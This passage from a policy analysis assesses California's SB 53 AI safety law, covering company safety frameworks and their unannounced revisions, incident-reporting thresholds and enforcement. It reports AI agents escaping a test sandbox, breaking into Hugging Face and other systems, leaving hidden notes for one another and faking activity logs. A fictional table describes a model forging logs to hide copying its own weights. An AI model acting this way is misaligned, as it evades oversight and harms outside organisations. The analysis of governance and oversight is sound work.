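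Reason Foundation is closer to the law's supporters than this suggests, since it too called SB 53 a "first step" and wanted the disclosures to inform later rules. But it warned that if the filings became a formality, the failure could push legislators "toward heavier tools". It would see those tools as a bad result of the law's failure, whereas many supporters would welcome them.

Legislators would also have to amend a law as narrow as SB 53 regularly just to keep it as strong as it was when Newsom signed it. Reason Foundation cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance often halves every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could use about an eighth of the computing to match a model that once took 10^26 operations, which would put the new model well below the law's threshold.

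The opposite worry is that legislators will never return to the subject. When a member proposes audits, her colleagues can answer that California already has an AI safety law and should wait to see how it works. The audit clause that the legislature dropped might itself have delayed audits. It would have required them from 2030, so opponents of requiring them in 2027 could have said that the date was already settled. A late amendment to SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

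The danger is greater in Congress, which Americans for Responsible Innovation feared could "lock in" an outdated standard. Wiener also worried about a "bare-bones" federal law that would preempt, or override, the states' own rules.

There is some reason to doubt that anyone could call AI regulation settled in California. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53 would not settle the public's main worries about AI, such as lost jobs and chatbots that harm teenagers. Voters who still have those worries will keep asking for laws. But legislators might satisfy them with rules on children's chatbots and leave SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk unchanged.

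### What would count against the forecast

Without a deadline, the forecast that SB 53 would be a first step can't be proven wrong, because its supporters can always say that stronger rules are still to come. If another law does pass, they can attribute it to SB 53 whether SB 53 worked or failed.

The forecast should count as correct only if stronger rules follow and there is some evidence that SB 53 contributed to them. A rule is stronger if it holds companies to a standard they did not write, requires outside checks, or punishes violations much more heavily, so a copy of SB 53 in another state would not count. Evidence that SB 53 contributed could include a later bill that builds on its text or a committee that relies on facts disclosed under it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 became law, and by November 2025 legislators in Illinois and Michigan had introduced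 bills with third-party audits, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Such bills might have succeeded without SB 53, as might a law passed in response to a serious accident.

| Route | Would support the forecast | Would count against it | Fair deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A stricter bill relies on frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports | Legislators debate stricter bills without using any of them | End of California's 2027 session |
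| Promises become duties | A legislature makes a published practice compulsory, or a court uses one to judge reasonable care | Companies delete or blur their firm promises | End of 2027 for legislatures, later for courts |
| Imitation | A state starts from SB 53 and adds audits or minimum standards | States copy it unchanged, or cut stricter bills down to match it | End of the 2026 sessions |
| Expertise | An agency recommends a specific change and a legislator takes it up | Agencies file thin reports that nobody uses | End of California's 2027 session |

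The deadlines differ because the state's first reports are not due until 1 January 2027, so December 2026 is too early to conclude that they have had no influence. The influence of the public frameworks can already be assessed, and so can the response of other states, which have had a full year to copy SB 53 or improve on it. By late 2027, California's legislators will have had the official reports for a whole session, which is enough time to judge the reports' influence too.

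Some events would count against the forecast sooner, because SB 53 would have made stronger rules harder to pass. Legislators might reject a stricter bill because they said SB 53 had dealt with the problem, or Congress might adopt California's disclosure rules and forbid the states to add to them.

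## Whether the published frameworks went beyond earlier voluntary ones

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks two years before California required them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that adopted it. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, promises to test for it, and states what it will do if a model has it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 would cover were "basically already doing these things".

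The frameworks were not especially strong by the risk management standards of other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

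Nuclear power is a hard standard for an industry this young, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. But the frameworks' vague wording matters a great deal for SB 53, which was about to require companies to comply with their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about their most important decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had kept its word. None of the twelve scored even 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers added that it remained legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

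### Who published what

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) assembled an archive of framework versions at the Oxford Internet Institute, which readers can use to follow the other developers' frameworks up to the late summer of 2026.

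| Developer | Latest version when Newsom signed SB 53 | What followed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | New document beside the old one |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | New document beside the old one |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Revised |
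| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April 2026 | Revised and renamed |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | New version, February 2026 | Revised |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | No later version in the archive | Unchanged |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025; new version, 30 June 2026 | Renamed, then heavily revised |

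A developer whose existing policy covered the ten topics did not need a new document on 1 January. Microsoft and Amazon may not have needed any document, since neither was among the five companies the San Francisco Public Press expected the law to cover.

xAI's December document comes closest to the relabelled policy that the no-change forecast predicted. The new title echoes the statute's own term. Of the 43 commitments in the August version, Zhu found that xAI had materially changed four, three of them for the better, and it added five more.

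OpenAI published its document almost five months after the law took effect. By then, a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking its own framework, an allegation OpenAI disputed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied that framework's relevant parts to particular legal duties. Anthropic distinguished between its two documents in a similar way.

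### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it wrote that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, would remain its voluntary policy and describe what it thought best practice should be. SB 53 makes the compliance framework binding but not the RSP.

The table combines Anthropic's own descriptions with passages that Zhu traced from one document to the other.

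| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Sabotage and misaligned models | Covered | Covered |
| AI that automates AI research | Covered | Covered, as a form of loss of control |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold as of July 2026 | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | No threshold as of July 2026 | Covered |
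| Harmful manipulation | No threshold as of July 2026 | Early risk tiers since March 2026 |
| Security audits | Detailed plans until February 2026 | A general promise of testing and independent review |
| List of further abilities to investigate | Promised until February 2026 | No counterpart |
| Deleting model weights for security reasons | Promised until February 2026 | No counterpart |
| Explaining revisions | Marked-up comparison for most versions | List of changes with justifications, within 30 days |

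The compliance framework is wider than the RSP, but not all of the difference is an addition. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, and the list of RSP thresholds it published in July describes the rewritten policy, so some of the difference may exist because the RSP shrank. Anthropic was also already studying cybersecurity risks outside the RSP's thresholds, so the change there was mainly in the status of that work.

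Anthropic's promise about security audits is now legally enforceable but less specific. Under the old RSP, Anthropic was to plan for independent validation of its risk assessments, an audit that sampled its security controls, and testing by expert attackers with an established reputation. The RSP no longer contains this passage. The nearest equivalent, quoted by Zhu, is a statement in the compliance framework that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic could now be fined for breaking that promise, but no one could show a violation unless the company did very little testing.

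Anthropic also seems to update its voluntary policy before the binding one. It issued version 3.4 of the RSP on 8 July 2026 and changed its compliance framework 16 days later, in part to match the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. An outsider would have difficulty establishing whether the threshold became stricter or looser. Anthropic lists what it changed in each version, but it had removed the three earlier texts from the website that hosts the framework by the time Zhu collected the documents.

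### Internal use and transparency reports

Firm new commitments on the internal use of models would have counted against the forecast of no change. The 2026 documents address internal use, but not very firmly.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, with respect to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This closely follows the wording of the statute's tenth topic, so OpenAI very likely included it because of SB 53. But OpenAI does not say which cases, and it may approve a model for internal use if it finds the remaining risk acceptable by "a holistic judgment", so it would be hard to name an internal use that clearly broke this commitment.

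Anthropic's public summary of its compliance framework mentions sabotage and loss of control, which are among the main dangers of using a powerful model in-house, but does not discuss internal use separately. Its more concrete measures are in the voluntary RSP. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the reports' scope includes some models that it uses only internally. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request external review of these reports since April and must approve the reviewers. These measures go well beyond what SB 53 requires, and the law does not oblige Anthropic to continue them.

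OpenAI's framework also says only that the company "may solicit" input from external experts, so releasing a model that no outsider had tested would not obviously violate anything. But OpenAI does state that covered models go through a set of evaluations before deployment, and that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. Skipping the evaluations would be a clear breach, and the attorney general could act on it because OpenAI made the statement in its SB 53 framework.

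The transparency reports have changed less, so the forecast of no change was about right for them. OpenAI treats its European "Safety and Security Model Report" as its transparency report under SB 53 and continues to publish details in system cards. Anthropic described system cards as an existing practice that the law was making mandatory.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. Checking would require access to the model's internal workings, which independent testers do not routinely get. A developer can therefore satisfy SB 53 with an honest account of its own tests even though nobody outside the company can verify the most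 important conclusions. The argument is strongest for loss of control. Behavioural tests work reasonably well for narrower questions, such as whether a model can already carry out a certain kind of cyberattack.

### Changes that companies did not announce

SB 53 gives developers 30 days to justify a material change to their frameworks. Zhu's study is the best evidence on how much readers learn from such explanations.

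Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Companies gave an account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and for 252 of them (64 percent), such a reader would have missed the change or its direction.

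That figure includes 134 changes where the company mentioned the general subject. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. In its list of changes, Microsoft mentions "adjusting" the schedule but not that the discussions became less frequent. If such mentions count as disclosure, the share of undisclosed changes falls to 30 percent.

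The figures depend on some debatable judgments. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the initial coding and all of the repeat coding, and no second human coded the changes independently. The models' codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on their direction, but less closely on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The true share could therefore be several points above or below 64 percent, though the broad pattern looks solid.

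SB 53 did not make revisions noticeably easier to follow. Five of the eight revisions came after it took effect, and 160 of their 239 material changes (67 percent) were silent by the stricter count, compared with 60 percent before. The five include a revision by the Korean company Naver and Anthropic's February rewrite of its RSP, which is not its framework under SB 53. Excluding those two leaves Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, for which Zhu's counts total 85 silent changes out of 129, or 66 percent.

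Most of these silent changes were probably legal, because a justification explains why a company changed its framework, and the statute does not require a list of what changed. Readers can still compare the old and new texts if somebody has kept the old one.

xAI's revision of June 2026 is harder to defend. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no account of them at all, whether in the document or in any post or statement. (They are not among the 160, since there was no account to test.) In the December version, xAI would accept a model for deployment only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a lenient limit, but anyone could check it. The June version has general criteria for acceptable risk in its place. Unless xAI published a justification somewhere that Zhu did not find it, the company appears to have missed a plain requirement of SB 53.

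Zhu also found that, across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure is a poor measure of SB 53's effect because it leaves out new commitments and includes revisions from as far back as 2024. The American developers' 2026 revisions look more varied.

| Revision in 2026 | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
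|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic's voluntary RSP, February | 56 | 4 | 26 |

Excluding the RSP, the companies weakened 50 commitments, strengthened 37 and added 86. These totals do not prove that the frameworks improved, because one deleted promise can matter more than twenty new ones. But they are evidence against the idea that lawyers simply removed whatever had become enforceable. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened.

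The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on much more than their frameworks, is consistent with this. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Anthropic again came first, despite its February rewrite.

### Promises to pause

The most important commitment in Anthropic's old RSP was to pause training if a model became capable enough to need stronger security and that security was not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a much narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. The promise does not apply when rivals are close behind, which is when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

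Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic explained at length why it abandoned this one, and Zhu classes the change as fully announced. But SB 53 did not require the explanation, because the promise was in the voluntary document.

Meta weakened a related promise in April. Its earlier framework barred the release of any model that reached its "high" risk level, and the new one allows release with mitigations, as Meta openly notes in its own list. The change is smaller than the new label suggests, because the framework still requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

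Companies were already making their promises more conditional before Newsom signed the law. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Each clause is understandable on its own, but together they let the least careful developer lower everyone's standards.

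*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. On balance, it still preferred honesty about a company's constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it is less reassuring about voluntary promises, because it suggests that the old one might not have held when it was needed.

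SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the promise had been in Anthropic's compliance framework, as long as Anthropic justified it publicly. The legislature could hardly have banned such changes without setting its own standard for telling weakenings from sensible corrections, such as dropping a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. A ban would also have given every developer a reason to put as few promises as possible in its first framework, since they would be promises it could not later withdraw.

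Those who predicted no change see this as the law's central flaw, since it mostly catches companies that break a promise without rewriting it first. The events of 2026 support that view for promises about pausing, because the law prevented neither change.

The forecast that SB 53 would be a first step gets mixed support. Zhu's count is the kind of evidence that supporters hoped public frameworks would produce, and it leads to a specific amendment, which would require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Industry would struggle to call that unworkable, since Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven RSP revisions. But in January a legislator who wanted to turn an industry promise to pause into law could have cited Anthropic's, and by March she no longer could.

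### How much of this came from California

Developers also rewrote these documents for European regulators. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign up must keep a safety framework, assess it at least once a year, and send each update to the EU's AI Office, explaining what changed and why. Many changes that look like effects of SB 53 could therefore have happened without it.

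In a few places, the wording suggests whether a change came from SB 53 or European law. Anthropic and OpenAI both added harmful manipulation to their frameworks, which suggests European influence because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it and both companies use the European term "systemic risk" for their categories. Their promise to list changes as well as justify them also looks European, but the 30-day deadline comes from SB 53. OpenAI's clause about internal models that circumvent oversight also follows SB 53. There is no good way to tell from the text which law prompted most of the other changes, including Meta's 57 new commitments, and competition between the companies also influenced the frameworks throughout.

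OpenAI's framework also shows how requirements differ between California and Europe. The 20-page document is the company's complete frontier AI framework in California, but for Europe, OpenAI describes it as the public summary of another framework.

Microsoft's less frequent reviews suggest that legal minimums can weaken a voluntary practice. The company said it was changing the schedule to match its "regulatory obligations", and both California and the European code set the minimum at one review a year.

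## Whether incident reporting told the state what it needed to know

A frontier AI framework describes how a company plans to manage a danger, and SB 53's incident reports are supposed to inform the state when the plan has failed. The no-change forecast was that companies would file few reports, and 2026 had enough incidents to test it. AI agents from at least three companies got into other organisations' computer systems, and California learned of it from public announcements.

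### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report only critical safety incidents, so the law's definition of that term determines which incidents they must report. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. The examples in the table are fictional.

| Kind of incident | Reportable | Not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | Thieves use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights, and nobody is hurt |
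| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | An unsupervised agent attacks a payment network and causes $1.2 billion in property losses | The same attack causes $900 million in losses |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | An agent running a chemical plant ignores an order to stop, and a worker is burned | The agent ignores the order, but the operators cut the power before anyone is hurt |
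| Deception of the developer by a frontier model to subvert controls or monitoring, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model doing routine programming forges its activity log to hide that it has copied its own weights to an outside server | The model does the same in a test that researchers built to see whether it would forge the log |

Under the law's definition, a developer that loses control of its model must report an incident that burns one person's hand, but not one that causes a $900 million loss if nobody is hurt. The law never defines "loss of control". A developer whose model weights are stolen can't know whether it has to report the theft until it finds out whether anybody was hurt as a result, perhaps months later and in another country.

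Deception is the only type of incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm, and there is an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This makes sense because researchers often test whether a model will deceive them, and OES would learn little from a report each time a model did. But the exception applies only to deception, so a developer would still have to report a death that its model caused during a test.

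### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had put the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for information about the test.

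The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

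METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later examined what the agents had done. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board where agents were leaving notes for one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

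### Whether OpenAI had to report it

On 10 August, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at OES, told them that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which part of the definition it failed to meet.

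He was clearly right about harm. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing made public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The only clause that might have applied was the one on deception, and the public discussion mostly skipped it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, listed the thresholds as she understood them: model size, money, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing mentions only death, bodily injury and damage. KQED wrote that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

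The agents' conduct fits the first part of that clause fairly well. They exchanged hidden messages although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and they falsified the records that a developer would use to see what they had done. The clause does not require every step to be deceptive, so their conduct could still fit even if OpenAI argued that the escape itself exploited a software flaw rather than deceiving anyone.

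The exception for evaluations is more contentious. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which goes further than the text does. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking against targets the company had set up, and the company did not want its agents to forge their logs or leave the test environment. The legislature did refer to evaluation in general elsewhere in the same section, where its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone primarily for "developing or evaluating" it.

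The narrower reading of the exception seems better, and under it OpenAI was not excused from reporting. A lawyer could argue for the broader reading, since a hacking test rewards a model for getting past defences and OpenAI had removed the filters so that its models would try. On that view, the test is meant to bring out the subversion of controls, no matter whose they are. But this stretches the exception a long way, because researchers who stage a deception know what they are looking for and can prepare for it, whereas OpenAI was surprised and another company suffered the consequences.

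OpenAI has a better defence in the requirement that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The dangers that the law counts as catastrophic include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both, but on a scale far too small to qualify. OpenAI's duty to report therefore depends on whether the attack showed that a disaster of the required size had become materially more likely.

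Snow's own testimony suggests that it did. He told the committees that these were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into uninvolved companies' live systems on their own, and that the companies expected criminals to use the same abilities deliberately. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, gave them reasons to think otherwise. The test had combined reduced safeguards with an unusually persistent, internal-only model, and he said these conditions did not represent normal deployment. His argument does not settle the matter either, because the law counts risks from developing a model and using it internally, as well as from releasing it.

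The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and the recommendations published with it that a developer cannot make this judgment with confidence. The group also raises the more basic doubt that public information does not show whether the internal model that did most of the damage was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the model used fewer, it was not a frontier model, and nothing it did on its own was reportable. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, were also involved.

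Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the text does not require it. He also reached it early. OpenAI was still investigating on 10 August, and Lindsay declined to classify the attack legally until the company had finished. METR and Redwood published their findings later that month. OES could have invited OpenAI to file a report anyway and settled the legal question afterwards, with little burden on either.

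Bauer-Kahan also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, and that she read the law as leaving "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a serious cyberattack.

OpenAI did report the attack to regulators in Europe. The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it does, as LawAI explains, and on a literal reading the attack might not have qualified there either. But the European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI has signed also count serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company can recognize without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

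### Incidents that became public in other ways

The day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Other incidents took longer to become public. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May, Mission Local reported.

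After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that Claude had not broken out of anything. An outside company running the test had mistakenly left it connected to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. The organisations it accessed had names very similar to those in the test. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

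SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of these incidents. None is known to have injured anyone. The packages on RubyGems were a danger to anyone who downloaded them, but the law counts deception only when a model deceives its own developer. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its contractor and no deception by Claude. Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model, in which case the law would not cover that incident, whatever the model did.

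The most important test of the forecast that SB 53 would change nothing is whether the law required anyone to tell the state about dangerous events that became known in other ways. SB 53 does badly on this test. Whether it required a report of the attack on Hugging Face is debatable, and it almost certainly didn't require reports of the other events. Snow acknowledged that the state knew of the incidents he described because they were disclosed voluntarily, not because the law required it.

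A report on the events in May might have been the most useful. If OpenAI had told OES then that its agents were getting into places they should not, the state would have had more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face to ask how the company was containing its tests. Alexandra Tsalidis objected that a law requiring reports only after injuries loses early warnings. Her objection was about stolen model weights, but it applies just as well to runaway agents.

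It is less clear that OES could have done much with a warning. More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Snow said that the state's cybersecurity centre had briefed developers on their duties after the summer's incidents and was still establishing procedures for responding to reports. A report also only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can choose to add more later.

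A confidential report would have been worse than a public announcement at alerting other developers. Anthropic reviewed its logs because OpenAI had published what happened. SB 53 lets OES pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers whose tests might have the same weakness. The law also does not require a developer to warn the company its model has attacked.

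Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. She was probably right about the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI published an account of it and let outsiders investigate. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident quiet. The incident involving the German website is more worrying because OpenAI had not disclosed it voluntarily.

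### How many reports OES has received

At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. He answered that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. He did not say how many reports, if any, it had received. The portal's web page does not give a number either, and Cal OES does not appear to have published one elsewhere by December 2026. The public therefore cannot tell whether developers have filed several reports or none.

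The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, which is reasonable because a report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. That hardly justifies withholding the number of reports. The law also allows OES to send the reports to the legislature, so Bauer-Kahan should not have needed a public hearing to find out whether there were any. The first official account should come in OES's annual report, due from January 2027.

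OES could have learned more from the confidential summaries on internal use than from the incident reports, since the summaries are due even if nothing has gone wrong. If OpenAI formally assessed what it noticed in May as a catastrophic risk, it should have sent OES a summary on its regular schedule. Snow said that OES "can receive" these summaries but did not say whether it had received any. LawAI points out that a developer only has to summarize the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

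### The state's defence

A spokesperson for OES told Mission Local in September that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, and a law that did would be a bad one, because OES would have to read about every stolen laptop and fraudulent email at the largest AI companies and might miss the report that mattered. But the critics were complaining about much rarer incidents, in which a company's own models attack an outsider without being told to.

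The spokesperson's defence also fits poorly with the reasons the legislature gave for the reporting system. According to SB 53's findings, timely reports are essential so that authorities learn about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and can respond if models develop abilities that may threaten the public. A group of agents breaking into another company is a good example of an emerging risk. The late amendments of September 2025 made the definition narrower than that purpose.

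Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations deal with which models and developers the law covers, not with what counts as a critical safety incident, and OES can't add new kinds of incident by regulation. The legislature can amend the definition, and Newsom has since ordered officials to recommend a broader one, but SB 53 itself includes no process for reviewing it.

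### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The version the California Legislature passed would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident". The table compares that duty with the deception clause, the only part of SB 53's definition that could plausibly apply to the attack.

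| | SB 53's deception clause | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Any of four events, including autonomous behaviour that no user requested and a critical failure of controls |
| Effect on risk | Shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
| Financial damage that counts as a disaster | More than $1 billion | At least $500 million |
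| Exception for evaluations | Those designed to elicit the deception | None |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | OES | Attorney general |

Wiener is right that there were several reporting pathways. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, which looks like autonomous behaviour that no user requested. The environment meant to contain them also failed, which looks like a critical failure of controls. Neither of these would have required OpenAI to consider whether its agents had deceived anyone or what its evaluation was designed to elicit.

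But SB 1047 also required companies to report an incident only if it increased the risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably severe harm. OpenAI could have told the attorney general that a hacking test with reduced safeguards had revealed a weakness in its testing but had not made such harm more likely. It can make much the same argument about SB 53. SB 1047 might not have covered the internal model either, since it applied only to models above SB 53's computing threshold and to certain versions derived from them.

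Even so, the reporting duty would have been harder to avoid under SB 1047. Its financial threshold was half of SB 53's, and it did not require the increase in risk to be material. Developers had 72 hours to report, starting as soon as they had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Wiener's claim is probably correct, because a careful lawyer would have advised OpenAI to report.

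The report would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July, so the attorney general might have learned of the attack only a few days before everyone else. SB 1047's ban on using unreasonably dangerous models would not have stopped the test either, because it exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

SB 1047's audits might have made more difference. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had backed SB 53, told Mission Local that mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent incidents in which companies lose control of their agents. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026 and given auditors access to whatever unredacted material they needed. Instead, OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. They could examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed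 not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An auditor under SB 1047 could have asked about both, although the first audit might not have been finished by July.

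## Whether the state can enforce the law

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can ask a court to fine a company under SB 53. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over AI agents that had attacked other organisations' computers, but the caption of his complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53. As of early December, he does not appear to have sought an SB 53 penalty from anyone.

This roughly matches the no-change forecast, but there are other possible explanations. Bonta may have known of no clear violation, or he may have decided that the older laws were more useful to him.

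### How Bonta could learn of a violation

SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to inspect developers, so Attorney General Rob Bonta depends heavily on their employees to report problems. The law's protection for these employees varies with their job and what they report, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
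|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (a "covered employee") | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by California's general whistleblower law | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

Suppose an engineer who works on a chatbot's appearance discovers that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. She can safely tell the attorney general, because skipping the test broke the law. If she instead discovers that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and her company has kept all its promises, neither SB 53 nor the general whistleblower law clearly protects her.

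It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could be a large share of a company's staff, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court may have to decide. Until one does, protection is least certain for employees outside the safety team who notice something dangerous.

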